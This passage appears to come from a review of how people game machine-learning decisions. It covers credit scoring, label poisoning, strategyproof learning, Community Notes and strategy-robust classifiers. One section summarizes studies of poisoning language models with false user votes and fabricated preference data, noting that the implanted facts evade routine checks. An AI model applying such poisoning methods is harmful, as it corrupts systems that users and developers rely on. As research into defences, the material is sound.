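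Djilani and colleagues protected the foundation models by attacking records in the context and putting the altered versions back with their true outcomes. With this defense, TabPFNv2 identified 41.2% of bad loans under attack and TabICL identified 39.6%. When they retrained the models' weights instead, the models identified only 12.0% and 20.4%. Changing the context lowered TabPFNv2's overall accuracy on clean data only from 68.1% to 67.5%, so it barely affected honest applicants. But when they prepared the context with the weaker CAPGD attack and then tested it with CAA, TabPFNv2 identified only 14.7% of bad loans.

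They also tested attackers who had no access to the model and practised on a substitute. False records made to fool VIME cut TabPFNv2's figure to 9.9%, almost as low as a direct attack did, while those made to fool STG cut it only to 52.1%. An attacker who used TabPFNv2 with a different sample of Lending Club's past loans as context cut it to 32.6%. Each of these attackers had real loan records with known outcomes, which most outsiders would struggle to get from a lender that doesn't publish them.

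A more recent study, *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026), found milder damage. The researchers used almost 400,000 Lending Club loans and let attackers change only six fields, including income, debt ratio and loan purpose. They trained and tested three kinds of classifier on every pairing of four attacks. Two were gradient attacks, which move each number by up to a fixed amount. A third, DeepFool, looks for the smallest change that flips the decision, and the fourth, salt-and-pepper noise, swaps some values for extreme ones.

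| Training of the transformer network | Defaults identified, clean | After PGD | After DeepFool | After salt-and-pepper noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 65.6% | 50.5% | 73.9% |
| On PGD | 73.9% | 94.3% | 72.9% | 71.6% |
| On salt-and-pepper noise | 72.5% | 62.5% | 46.7% | 70.3% |
| On a mixture of all four | 75.0% | 95.4% | 75.6% | 72.8% |

The network trained on PGD identified more defaulters when they lied than when they told the truth. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that PGD shifts the fields by a fixed amount, which the network learns to recognize. The attack also seems to have altered only the defaulters' records, because the share of good borrowers accepted was the same before and after it. Real applicants choose how much to exaggerate, and people who would repay also exaggerate, so the additional detections would probably disappear in practice. The DeepFool results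 are more convincing because that attack doesn't shift the fields by a fixed amount.

Training on noise made the network slightly worse against every attack in the table, including noise itself, at the threshold the paper used. Training on a mixture of attacks worked best overall, and the network still accepted about 84% of good borrowers, as it did after ordinary training. But it was tested only on the four attacks it had trained on, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle a new one. The general pattern was the same on a smaller dataset from another lender, Prosper.

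### What the scores mean for self-reported data

A robust accuracy of 70% means that one attack, with one particular budget, failed to flip 70% of the cases tested. A better attack could flip more, as CAPGD did with RLN. It is also hard to tell from the budget how large a lie it allows. Niewzwaag and colleagues rescaled each number to run from 0 to 1 and let the gradient attacks move it by up to 0.1. If the highest income in the data were $500,000, every applicant could add up to about $50,000 a year, when the median income was $64,000. The attacks also don't keep the debt ratio consistent with the new income, so a lender that calculates the ratio would catch some of the altered records.

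The tests also assume that everyone who would gain from an attack carries out an effective one. In Indonesia, however, most television owners hid nothing. When few people attack, a defence that loses some accuracy on honest records can do more harm than good. In the TabularBench results, adversarial training lowered VIME's clean score from 67.0% to 65.5% and raised its attacked score from 2.4% to 10.4%. If attackers are otherwise typical of the people behind bad loans, the trained version identifies more bad loans only when at least 16% of those people attack. Models of how the average applicant responds avoid this worst-case assumption, but they need data on what applicants do.

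Estornell and colleagues object to a budget that caps how far the answers can move, because a big lie on a form takes no more effort than a small one. In their view, the risk of an audit better describes what deters lying. Their objection is a serious problem for attacks that measure distance, because a classifier that withstands a $100 lie may fail against a $10,000 one.

Cost-aware models can include the risk of being caught. Kireev and colleagues suggest that an attacker could estimate the probability of this and subtract the expected loss from the gain. Suppose the applicant who pays $35 for false answers that bring a loan worth $200 would lose the loan and be fined $300 if audited. With an audit probability of *p*, the expected profit is 200 − 35 − 500*p* dollars, which is zero when *p* is 33%. The applicant can expect to gain $65 if *p* is 20% and to lose $35 if it is 40%.

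This answers the objection only in part. Suppose the audit risk is the only deterrent to lying and is the same for every answer. If the risk is high enough, nobody lies and an ordinary classifier will do. If it is too low, every valid answer is within the attacker's budget, and the lender has to ignore the self-reported fields, just as it would without audits. Robust training helps in neither case. It can help when bigger lies cost more, for example because they need better forged documents or because the lender audits high claims more often. The lender then has to estimate how quickly the cost rises, and if it underestimates how big a lie can be and still be profitable, its training will omit some profitable lies. When Kireev and colleagues trained a classifier against attackers with a budget of 10 and tested it against a budget of 1,000, the attackers made a high profit.

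## False reports in the training data

Adversarial training starts from past records that the lender trusts. Those records often come from earlier applicants, who had the same reasons to give false answers, so a classifier trained on them can be wrong from the start.

### How false records change the rule

Suppose 100 past borrowers stated a monthly income of $3,000. Half told the truth, and 10% of these defaulted. The other half earned $2,000, and 30% of them defaulted. A lender that has only the stated figures would conclude that 20% of people who earn $3,000 default, which is twice the real risk. As long as new applicants lie at the same rate, 20% is still the right average for those who state $3,000. But if the lender starts checking payslips, it will overestimate the risk of applicants who are confirmed to earn $3,000 until it retrains its classifier on verified incomes.

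Applicants can also leave a question blank when the true answer would hurt them. Suppose that 900 borrowers truthfully report no evictions and 10% of them default, while 100 skip the question and 40% of them default. Some software fills blanks with the most common answer, which here would record all 1,000 people as having no evictions, with a default rate of 13%. The classifier would then overestimate the risk of borrowers who truthfully report no evictions. If the lender instead treats a blank as a separate answer, the classifier learns to associate blanks with default and also assigns a higher risk to people who simply overlooked the question.

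A label is the outcome that a classifier learns to predict. A lender knows from its own accounts who repaid, but an agency may have to ask people what happened to them. Suppose an agency wants to use people's earlier shelter stays to predict who will become homeless again. It phones eight people after a year and chooses the cut-off that misclassifies the fewest of them.

| Earlier stays | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
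|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly homeless again | no | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Answer on the phone | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

With true answers, the best cut-off is six stays, which misclassifies only the person with three stays. But the person with four stays falsely answers "yes", so a cut-off of six appears to make two mistakes and a cut-off of three only one. The agency therefore chooses three. This one false label changes the prediction for everyone with three, four or five stays, and the new rule actually misclassifies two of the eight people instead of one.

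In a large dataset, one label rarely matters this much. But a group that agrees to give the same false answer can move the cut-off, and if the agency keeps retraining to counter gaming, the group can try again each time.

### A limit that no method can beat

Kearns and Li showed in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that a learner can guarantee an error rate below *e* only if the corrupted share of its training data is below *e*/(1 + *e*). For an error rate of 5%, that limit is about 4.8%.

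The proof describes two situations that produce identical data. Suppose a lender has 105 records marked "repaid" and 105 marked "defaulted", and knows that five of each are false.

| Purpose of the loan | Marked "repaid" | Marked "defaulted" |
|---|---|---|
| Home repairs | 95 | 0 |
| Car | 5 | 5 |
| Wedding | 5 | 5 |
| Holiday | 0 | 95 |

Two explanations fit the table perfectly. Either people repay car loans and default on wedding loans, and the records that show otherwise are false, or the reverse is true. Whatever the lender decides about cars and weddings, it will be wrong about 5% of good borrowers or 5% of bad ones under at least one explanation. More data in the same proportions would not help. If only three records in each pile were false, the true ones would outnumber them and the lender could go with the majority.

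The limit rests on strong assumptions about the attacker. Chance determines which records the attacker can corrupt, but the attacker can change the features and label of those records to anything. The attacker also knows the true rule and the learning method, and has unlimited computing power. The method has to work for any mix of applicants. Under these assumptions, the limit applies to every method, however much data or time it uses. If labels are only flipped at random, learning can succeed even when nearly half of them are wrong.

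*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this setting from "nasty noise", in which the attacker also chooses which records to corrupt. Nasty noise is closer to real life, because applicants decide whether to lie and their lies can cluster where they matter most.

In Colombia, officials or applicants altered the scores of perhaps three million people out of 18 million. If one record in six is false, no method can guarantee an error rate below 20%. A classifier trained on such records could still be wrong less often than that, because real liars seldom arrange their lies to make two explanations fit the data equally well.

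Kearns and Li also found that, with plenty of data, ordinary fitting is good enough when the corrupted share is below a quarter of *e*, or 1.25% for an error rate of 5%. According to the abstract of *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*, the number of records needed depends on the inverse square of the corrupted share's distance from the limit, so halving a small distance roughly quadruples that number.

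### Rules under which lying does not pay

Some researchers try to design learning rules that give people no reason to lie. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever other people report.

Suppose five tenants share a heating system and want it on for 4, 5, 6, 8 and 12 hours a day. Each wants the final number to be as close as possible to their own. If the landlord uses the mean, truthful reports give 7 hours, but the tenant who wants 8 can report 13 and get exactly 8. If the landlord uses the median, the middle value, truthful reports give 6. Any report of 6 or more from the same tenant leaves the result at 6, and a lower report moves it further from 8. With the median, none of the five tenants can bring the result closer to the number they want by reporting a false one.

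The mean minimizes the sum of squared errors, and the median minimizes the sum of absolute errors. *Incentive compatible regression learning* (Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, 2010) extends the contrast to regression, which fits a formula that predicts a number. It assumes that each person supplies one record and cares only about the prediction for that record. If the formula minimizes absolute errors, with a fixed way of breaking ties, no group can lie so that some members gain and none lose. If it minimizes squared errors, as the most common method does, someone can gain by lying in all but trivial settings. A laboratory study by Perote and colleagues, cited in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), also found more misreporting under the squared-error method than under a strategyproof one.

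Removing the incentive to lie reduces accuracy. The tenants' squared errors add up to 40 around the mean and 45 around the median. Huang and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the total is twice the minimum when fitting a single number and *d* + 1 times the minimum when fitting a formula with *d* coefficients. A formula with ten features and a constant has 11 coefficients, so its squared error could be 12 times that of the best fit. No strategyproof rule without randomness can guarantee a smaller multiple. A rule that exactly fits the reports of a few randomly chosen people can keep the expected total below twice the minimum, but only if people care about the average size of their error and not its square.

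*Algorithms for strategyproof classification* (Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2012) studies yes/no decisions, with a company's spam filter as one example. Suppose the filter must either deliver or block everything from the sales department. One manager has labelled two messages as work and one as spam, and another has labelled two as spam. Three of the five labels are "spam", so the filter blocks everything. If the first manager falsely labels the spam message as work, the filter delivers everything, which that manager prefers.

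The remedy is to count all of a manager's messages under the label that manager used most. The first manager then contributes three votes for "work" without lying, and the filter delivers the messages. But this gets three of the five messages wrong, while blocking them would have got two wrong. This method can make up to three times as many mistakes as the best decision, and Meir and colleagues proved that no strategyproof method without randomness can guarantee better. A carefully weighted random choice reduces the factor to two.

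For filters with more than two possible settings, they considered managers who all label the same messages. Choosing a manager at random and fitting the filter to that person's labels alone keeps the expected number of mistakes within three times the minimum. They report that strategyproof methods cannot come close to the best accuracy without some restriction like shared messages. In *Strategyproof Learning with Advice*, Balkanski and Zhu (2024) use an outside prediction to reduce this loss of accuracy, and they limit how much accuracy is lost if the prediction is wrong.

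People can get around these rules with money or false names. If the tenant who wants 6 hours reports 8, the median rises to 8. That tenant is 2 hours worse off, but the tenants who want 8 and 12 are each 2 hours better off and could pay for the false report. The tenant who wants 12 could also submit four extra forms under invented names, which would raise the median to 12.

Strategyproof rules are also a poor fit for loans and benefits. A loan applicant wants approval, whether or not the prediction is accurate. If every tenant wanted as much heating as possible, they would all exaggerate and the median would rise with their reports. As *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (2018) notes, most of this research assumes features are public and people can lie only about labels. Loan applicants, however, usually lie about features. The rules work better when people label or rate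 things for a system they will all use.

### Discarding suspect records

Robust fitting limits the influence of unusual records, on the assumption that some people will lie. A trimmed mean, for example, drops the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest. For the five tenants it gives 6.3 hours, and it still does if the tenant who wants 12 reports 24. To fit a formula, a program can fit it to all the records, drop or give less weight to those furthest from the fit, and repeat. These methods don't identify which reports are false. The trimmed mean drops the tenant's honest 12 just as it would a false 24, so people with unusual but real circumstances lose their influence.

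The method fails when enough false reports agree with each other to look normal. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2017) covers the case where a large part of the data could be false. One of its approaches produces a short list of possible answers instead of a single one. A decision-maker would then need some trusted records to choose between them.

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, uses a filter of this kind. Volunteers write notes on misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. A model explains each rating as

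rating ≈ *μ* + *i*<sub>u</sub> + *i*<sub>n</sub> + *f*<sub>u</sub>*f*<sub>n</sub>,

where *μ* is the general level of ratings, *i*<sub>u</sub> is how generous the rater is, *i*<sub>n</sub> is how helpful the note is, and the last term is high when the rater and the note lean the same way politically. The system publishes a note if its estimated helpfulness is high and its estimated lean is small. It also discards everyone whose ratings match the final verdicts less than two thirds of the time.

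In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published Community Notes code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, every note the system published was unhelpful. The system filters out raters who disagree too often with its verdicts, and this removed most bad raters while they were rare. Beyond about 12%, the bad raters shifted the verdicts to match their own ratings, so they passed the filter.

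Dishonest raters who marked down only notes with a certain political lean had to make up about 20% of the total to suppress all the helpful notes on that side. Notes on the other side were almost unaffected. When honest raters were polarized or chose notes according to their lean, dishonest raters making up as little as 5% of the total could suppress 90% of the helpful notes they targeted.

These results come from simulations that assume bad raters can recognize a helpful note. Even without bad raters, the system failed to publish 30–40% of helpful notes. But the simulations scattered the bad raters at random across the notes. Each note received about 92 ratings on average, so a group targeting a single note could probably suppress it with far fewer people.

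### Paying for answers that nobody can check

Some reports, such as patients' ratings of a clinic, can't be checked against a correct answer. Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, pays people according to how well their answers predict other people's.

*Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) gives numbers that can be applied to the clinic. Suppose 100 patients visit it, and each has a two-thirds chance of finding it good. Patients who find it good expect 80% of the others to agree, and those who find it bad expect 60% to agree. The scheme turns each patient's answer into the matching forecast of another patient's answer, with a chance *g* of "good" and *b* of "bad". It pays 2*p* − (*g*² + *b*²), where *p* is the chance that the forecast gave to the other patient's actual answer.

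| Patient's answer | Payment if the other says "good" | Payment if the other says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.92 | −0.28 |
| Bad | 0.28 | 0.68 |

If everyone else is honest, a patient who found the clinic good can expect a reward of 0.68 for saying so and 0.36 for lying. A patient who found it bad can expect 0.52 for telling the truth and 0.20 for lying. Honest patients can therefore expect a higher reward in both cases, even though nobody ever finds out whether the clinic is good.

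Patients can earn more by colluding than by answering honestly. If all 100 agree to say "good", each receives 0.92, compared with an average of 0.63 for honest answers. With these numbers, at least 28 patients must always say "good" for the group to earn more than they would by being honest. Han and colleagues prove that there is such a threshold, which depends on the number of people, their expectations and the payment formula.

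Some later schemes pay people the most when they answer honestly, but Han and colleagues know of none that does so when each person answers only one question. Another option is in effect an audit, in which a few answers are compared with the truth. *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure* (2025) cites a finding that even a low probability of checking can be enough if a trusted evaluator exists.

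Peer prediction also requires people's experiences to be related. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains that if what one person observes doesn't help predict what another will report, giving the same answer every time pays at least as well as honesty. The method is therefore useful for ratings but not for most loan forms, since one applicant's income is little help in predicting another's. The payment would also have to outweigh the value of the loan.

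### False feedback to chatbots

Companies also train chatbots on users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained a model to predict which answers from Meta's AI chatbot would receive a "Love" reaction. They did no major filtering of the reactions and kept adversarial examples. The chatbot's training also used expert ratings and a separate model that penalized harmful answers, which would limit the influence of false reactions.

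Making training strategyproof, so that no rater can gain by lying, would greatly lower the quality it can guarantee. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single dishonest rater can, in the worst case, make an existing training method produce an almost arbitrarily bad result by exaggerating a preference about something nobody cares about. But a fully strategyproof method with *k* raters can guarantee at most 1/*k* of the best achievable average satisfaction, or a tenth with ten raters. The paper's compromise uses a median of the raters' estimated preferences. Under further assumptions, this leaves only a small incentive to lie, which shrinks as each rater supplies more data.

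In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated attackers who could only write prompts and vote a language model's answers up or down. When 10% of 2,000 training records contained false votes in favour of a made-up fact, the model chose that fact in 51–65% of two-option questions, up from 5%. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a routine check of overall performance would have missed the attack.

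The number of false records mattered more than their share. In a test with false financial news, about 100 false records among 10,000 honest ones led the model to choose the false claim 73% of the time, compared with 34% before the attack. If this holds for larger systems, a company can't rely on data from honest users to cancel out false records from a small group.

The effect was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. With up to 5,000 training records, it went back to what it had known before the attack, for both the made-up facts and the false news. Even when half of 10,000 records were false, it repeated the false claim in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of the model's solutions when 10% of the records were false. Hillel and colleagues used small models with about seven billion parameters. A company's own safeguards might stop some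 of these votes before training.

Attackers who can write the training examples themselves have more power. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), false preferences made up 8% of the training data for a small model that answers questions about images. In one task, the model gave the attacker's answer about 80% of the time, while its accuracy on unaffected questions was 86%. Further training on the same data did not remove the effect.

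## Training a classifier that expects to be gamed

Adversarial training prepares a classifier for the most damaging false record that an attacker could submit. Most applicants don't search for that record, and many don't lie at all. In strategy-robust training, the decision-maker instead predicts how applicants will respond to each possible rule, and fits the classifier to the data they will then submit.

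### Choosing a rule with the response in mind

In the game that Hardt and colleagues describe, applicants respond to a published rule *f*. Let Δ(*x*) be the best response of an applicant whose true features are *x*, and let *h*(*x*) be the decision that this applicant deserves. The decision-maker looks for the *f* that maximizes

the probability that *f*(Δ(*x*)) = *h*(*x*).

Suppose a lender wants to accept everyone whose true score is above 60. Each false point costs an applicant $1, and the loan is worth $30 to them. If the cut-off is 60, applicants with true scores between 30 and 60 can gain by lying. Raising the cut-off to 90 fixes this, because only applicants with true scores above 60 can then reach it for less than the loan is worth. The lender accepts exactly the people it wanted, even though many of the scores it receives are false.

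This example is easy because a single number describes each applicant. Hardt and colleagues found that the same approach works with many features if the manipulation cost is "separable", which means that it has the form

*c*(*x*, *x′*) = max{0, *c*<sub>2</sub>(*x′*) − *c*<sub>1</sub>(*x*)}.

In the simplest case, every set of features has a price, and an applicant pays the difference in price between the features they present and the ones they have. At the school that selects pupils by the number of books at home, a family could sell a $100 violin and buy $100 worth of books at no net cost, so a rule that favours books cannot keep out violin owners. The school may as well add up the value of everything a family owns and set a cut-off for the total.

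A program can find that cut-off quickly. It calculates the price of each past applicant's true features, counts the wrong decisions each possible cut-off would produce once everyone had responded to it, and keeps the one with the fewest. With enough past cases, the result is almost as accurate as any rule can be against applicants who respond this way. But if the value of a family's possessions is a poor predictor of how a child will do at school, even the best possible rule will make many mistakes.

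In a test on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, the method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were only roughly right. It can also handle several ways of cheating, each with its own price list, by setting a cut-off for each list and accepting only applicants who pass them all. But with 1,000 past cases, it has to try about a million combinations of cut-offs for two price lists, and about 10<sup>15</sup> for five.

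### Why the general problem is hard

Without such a structure, the decision-maker can't judge each set of answers separately. Suppose that accepting answer A lets in two deserving applicants and three undeserving ones who can fake it. Accepting answer B lets in two other deserving applicants and the same three undeserving ones. Accepting either answer alone does more harm than good. Accepting both lets in four deserving applicants and still only three undeserving ones, which is better than accepting neither. With 30 possible answers, there are more than a billion combinations to compare.

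Hardt and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for solving it would also solve many famously difficult problems. Their proof turns one of these, a logic puzzle called 3SAT, into a question about which applicants to accept. The result holds even if costs behave like ordinary distances and the decision-maker already knows what every applicant deserves. It applies to finding a rule that comes extremely close to the best one, so a rough approximation might still be easy to find.

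Later work looked for easier versions of the problem. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), even finding a local optimum, a rule that no small change would improve, is hard in general. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) considers rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. A program can learn these rules efficiently if a given change is equally burdensome for everyone and every undeserving applicant wants acceptance at least as much as any deserving one. If people's preferences can vary in any way, finding the rule that best fits the past cases becomes NP-hard, although another learning method might still work.

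### Dropping features and keeping the rule secret

The simplest alternative is to drop every feature that people can fake. This treats each feature as either impossible or effortless to change, when most are somewhere in between. Dropping features can also leave a classifier not much better than chance, as Kireev and colleagues found with home loans. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) simulated rules that could use only the features that were hardest to change, and some predicted worse than rules that could use all the features. In extreme cases, no remaining feature predicted well enough for the program to use it.

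Keeping the rule secret lets a classifier go on using every feature, but it fails once somebody works out the rule. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a lender in Africa that scored people on how they used their phones. A fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study the lender's decisions for months, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

A decision-maker can also reveal part of a rule. Suppose the lender in the earlier example uses a cut-off of 80. If applicants know this, everyone with a true score above 50 will find it worth lying. If they instead think there is a two-thirds chance that the cut-off is 80 and a one-third chance that it is far out of reach, they will spend at most two thirds of $30, or $20, on reaching 80, so only people above 60 will try. With more doubt than this, the lender loses people it wants. For example, if applicants put the chance at one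 half, they will spend at most $15, and those between 60 and 65 won't try.

*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) uses a similar example in a proof. The decision-maker can truthfully rule out some of the cut-offs applicants think possible, and tries to leave them with the right amount of doubt. Choosing which to rule out is NP-hard if applicants can start with any beliefs.

The lender could get the same borrowers by publishing a cut-off of 90. But a person with a true score of 70 would then have to buy 20 false points instead of 10, so some doubt about the cut-off can save deserving applicants money. That doubt will last only until applicants compare their results.

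### Fitting the rule to the shifted data

Björkegren and colleagues avoid the hardest computations by using a linear decision rule and a quadratic cost. The decision is an amount, such as the size of a loan, equal to α + β*x*, where *x* is a feature, β is its weight and α is a constant. Changing the feature from *x* to *x′* costs ½*c*(*x′* − *x*)², so doubling the change quadruples the cost.

The applicant chooses the *x′* that maximizes

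α + β*x′* − ½*c*(*x′* − *x*)².

One more unit of *x′* adds β to the decision and *c*(*x′* − *x*) to the cost. The applicant stops where the two are equal, which is at *x′* = *x* + β/*c*. With several features, β becomes a list of weights and *c* becomes a table of costs, *C*, which can also show how changing one feature makes another easier or harder to change. The response is then

*x′* = *x* + *C*<sup>−1</sup>β.

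Ordinary regression chooses the α and β that minimize the average of (*y* − α − β*x*)², where *y* is the amount that the person should get. The strategy-robust version minimizes the average of

(*y* − α − β(*x* + *C*<sup>−1</sup>β))².

The weights appear twice because they determine both how much each feature counts and how far people will move it.

An example with one feature shows the effect. Suppose that *y* = *x* and that *x* has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Half of the applicants can't change *x* at all, and the other half move it by 2β. The ease of manipulation, 1/*c*, is therefore 0 for some people and 2 for others, which gives it a variance of 1. It has nothing to do with *x*. If α corrects for the average shift, the average squared error is

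(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the information lost by giving *x* too little weight. The second comes from the differences between people's shifts. Those differences are proportional to β, and the rule multiplies them by β again.

An ordinary regression on honest data would set β to 1. Once people responded to that rule, its error would be 1.00, the same as if it ignored *x*. The best weight, about 0.59, gives an error of 0.29. If the decision-maker also failed to correct for the average shift, the error at β = 1 would be 2.00.

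If everyone moved *x* by the same amount, α would cancel the shift, and a weight of 1 would give no error. Gaming damages these predictions only because some people do more of it than others. A simulation in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) illustrates that equal gaming is still wasteful, since everyone puts effort into changes that gain them nothing. Unequal gaming can even improve predictions if the people who find it easiest are also the ones who deserve more, in which case the method gives the feature extra weight.

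### Retraining after people respond

Many companies fit an ordinary rule, wait until people have gamed it, and refit it to the new data. In the example with one feature, retraining would go as follows.

| Round | Weight on *x* | Error after people respond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| Eventually | 0.68 | 0.32 |
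| Strategy-robust rule | 0.59 | 0.29 |

A high weight leads to heavy gaming, so *x* predicts poorly in the next regression and gets a lower weight. People then game *x* less, the data improve, and the weight goes back up. In round 4 the weight happens to come very close to the best one, but retraining moves it away again. Even if the lender started from the best weight of 0.59, a regression on the resulting data would give 0.74.

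To minimize error, the decision-maker has to keep the weight below the level that the latest data seem to justify. Frankel and Kartik reach the same conclusion in *Improving Information*, where they recommend committing to a rule that responds less to the data than the one retraining would settle on.

Retraining doesn't always settle on a stable rule. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case with three features, the most informative of which was also the easiest to change. An ordinary regression had an error of 0.25 on its training data and 4,198 once people changed their features in response. Retraining alternated between rules that relied heavily on that feature and rules that didn't. After 1,000 rounds, the error was still 8,401 in one round and 1,101 in the next, although each rule had fit its own training data well. The strategy-robust rule had an error of 6.86. The researchers chose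 these settings to show how large the damage can be, and they knew the true distribution of the costs of changing features, which a real lender would have to estimate.

### A test with phone users in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues also tested their method on real people, which they believe nobody had done before. Some lenders in Kenya decide on small loans by analysing how applicants use their phones. The researchers couldn't legally make loans to the participants, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid cash rewards. The experiment had 1,557 participants, according to the April 2020 version of their paper.

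In some weeks the app paid people a fixed amount, to see how they normally used their phones. In others it offered a randomly chosen reward for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The researchers used the responses to estimate the manipulation costs. By their estimates, a reward of one cent per text would lead a typical person to send almost 30 more texts a week, while one cent per call would lead to only about two more calls. The 10% of participants who were best at gaming could change their behaviour at least twice as easily as the worst 10%.

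The last stage imitated a lending decision. The app offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whose phone use resembled that of a particular group, such as high earners. The researchers randomly assigned each person either a standard rule or a strategy-robust one, each using at most three features. They also chose at random who would see the rule and a calculator showing how much different behaviour would earn. The standard rule for income gave more money to people who made more calls and sent fewer texts. The strategy-robust rule put only about a quarter as much weight on the number of texts sent.

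The next table shows the typical gap between what the app paid and what it should have paid, across all the characteristics tested. The figures come from the October 2025 version of Björkegren and colleagues' paper.

| Rule | Hidden | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%, while disclosing the strategy-robust rule raised its error by 11%. The disclosed strategy-robust rule had a 9.3% higher error than the hidden standard rule, which is the comparison a lender would make if it switched methods and published its rule at the same time. For income alone, the difference between the two disclosed rules could have been due to chance.

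The *American Economic Review* has since accepted the paper, and Björkegren and colleagues' appendix of August 2026 gives the same four errors. It also gives results for people the researchers had never paid to change the behaviours in the rule they faced. In this group, disclosure did not raise the error of either rule. The standard rule's error was $5.12 when hidden, though this estimate is imprecise, and $4.68 when disclosed. The strategy-robust rule still did better when both were disclosed, with an error of $4.11. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that the method helps under disclosure than it gives about how much disclosure raises error.

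The 23% may also be higher than a typical lender would see. The researchers chose characteristics partly because the two methods gave different rules for them, and they acknowledge in the appendix that this favours rules that are sensitive to gaming. The predictions were also weak. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so paying everyone the same amount would have been almost as accurate as using the phone data.

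The inputs were behaviours, not statements, so a participant who sent 50 extra texts really had sent them, and each one took some effort. The formula *x* + β/*c* suits self-reported features only if bigger lies also take more effort. If every lie takes the same effort, people will either tell the truth or claim whatever benefits them most, and a rule fitted to small, gradual shifts will be wrong about both groups.

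A lender would also have to find out what gaming the rule costs its applicants. Measuring this by paying people to lie on loan forms is impractical, but guesses may help. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, most of them online survey workers, how much Kenyans would change their phone use for a given reward. Their answers correlated only 0.30 with the measured costs. Even so, in a simulation of predicting income, using the guesses cut the error of a disclosed rule from $3.88 to $3.64, while using the measured costs cut it to $3.59.

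### Making it pointless to leave answers blank

A lender can also plan for applicants who leave a question blank to hide a bad answer. Suppose 400 applicants are split evenly among people with zero, one, two and three past evictions, whose default rates are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The lender assigns anyone who leaves the question blank the average risk of everyone who does so. If all 400 leave it blank, that average is 25%, so people with zero or one eviction gain by answering. The average for the rest is then 35%, so people with two evictions answer too. Only those with three are left, and the lender assigns them a risk of 40%, the same as if they had answered.

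The lender can skip these steps by counting a blank as the worst answer from the start. If the score is a sum of points, the lender can give zero points for both a blank and the worst answer to each question. Nobody can then raise their score by leaving something out.

The effect of one feature sometimes depends on another. A mortgage might count in favour of an applicant with a job but against one without, who would then prefer not to mention it. The program can calculate the score with every possible combination of optional answers left blank and give the applicant the highest. With ten optional questions, that means 1,024 scores. The applicant gains nothing by hiding the mortgage because the program has already considered the score without it. Taking the highest score doesn't recover the lost information, so the lender has to include this step when fitting the rule.

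Counting blanks as evictions hurts applicants who have nothing to report. Suppose another 100 applicants have just arrived in the country and have no rental history, and that 10% of them default. If a blank counts as three evictions, the lender estimates their risk at 40%, four times the actual rate. If the lender instead assigns blanks a risk of 25%, the average for the newcomers and the people with three evictions, people with two evictions will start leaving the question blank as well. The lender can't be fair to the newcomers and also remove the reason to hide evictions unless it can check who has no history. None of this stops applicants from inventing good answers.

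### Rewarding genuine improvement

Some rules are designed to change how applicants respond rather than correct for it. In the earlier example of a lender with no checks, an applicant who was one point short could fake assets at a cost of 0.2, fake income at 0.3 or earn a credential at 0.6. Suppose the lender keeps the weight on the credential at 1 but reduces the weight on income to 0.45 and on assets to 0.3. Faking either income or assets now costs about 0.67 per point, so an applicant who is still one point short does best to earn the credential, as they would if audits made lying risky enough. But real income and assets now count for less than half as much as before.

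The lender also needs to know whether earning the credential makes people more likely to repay. Careful people may both earn credentials and repay their loans, without one causing the other. If so, the new rule would lead applicants to spend time and money on a credential that doesn't help them repay. Miller and colleagues proved that designing a rule that encourages improvement requires working out cause and effect. Data on past borrowers often isn't enough to do this. The effect is clearer in some cases, such as Björkegren and colleagues' example of an exam that leads students to study and so to learn.

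### What stricter thresholds cost honest applicants

Raising the cut-off from 60 to 90 gave the lender in the first example a perfect result, but an applicant with a true score of 70, who used to get the loan without buying any points, now has to buy 20 false ones. In 2019 Milli and colleagues called the average cost of acceptance for deserving applicants the "social burden" of a rule. They proved that, in their model, this burden rises whenever a decision-maker gains accuracy by guarding against gaming.

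The burden can also be unequal. If a false point costs some people $2 instead of $1, perhaps because they know nobody who can help, they can afford at most 15 points. They then need a true score above 75 to get a loan, while everyone else needs only 60. Members of a group that finds gaming harder can therefore lose loans they deserve, even if they are just as likely to repay.

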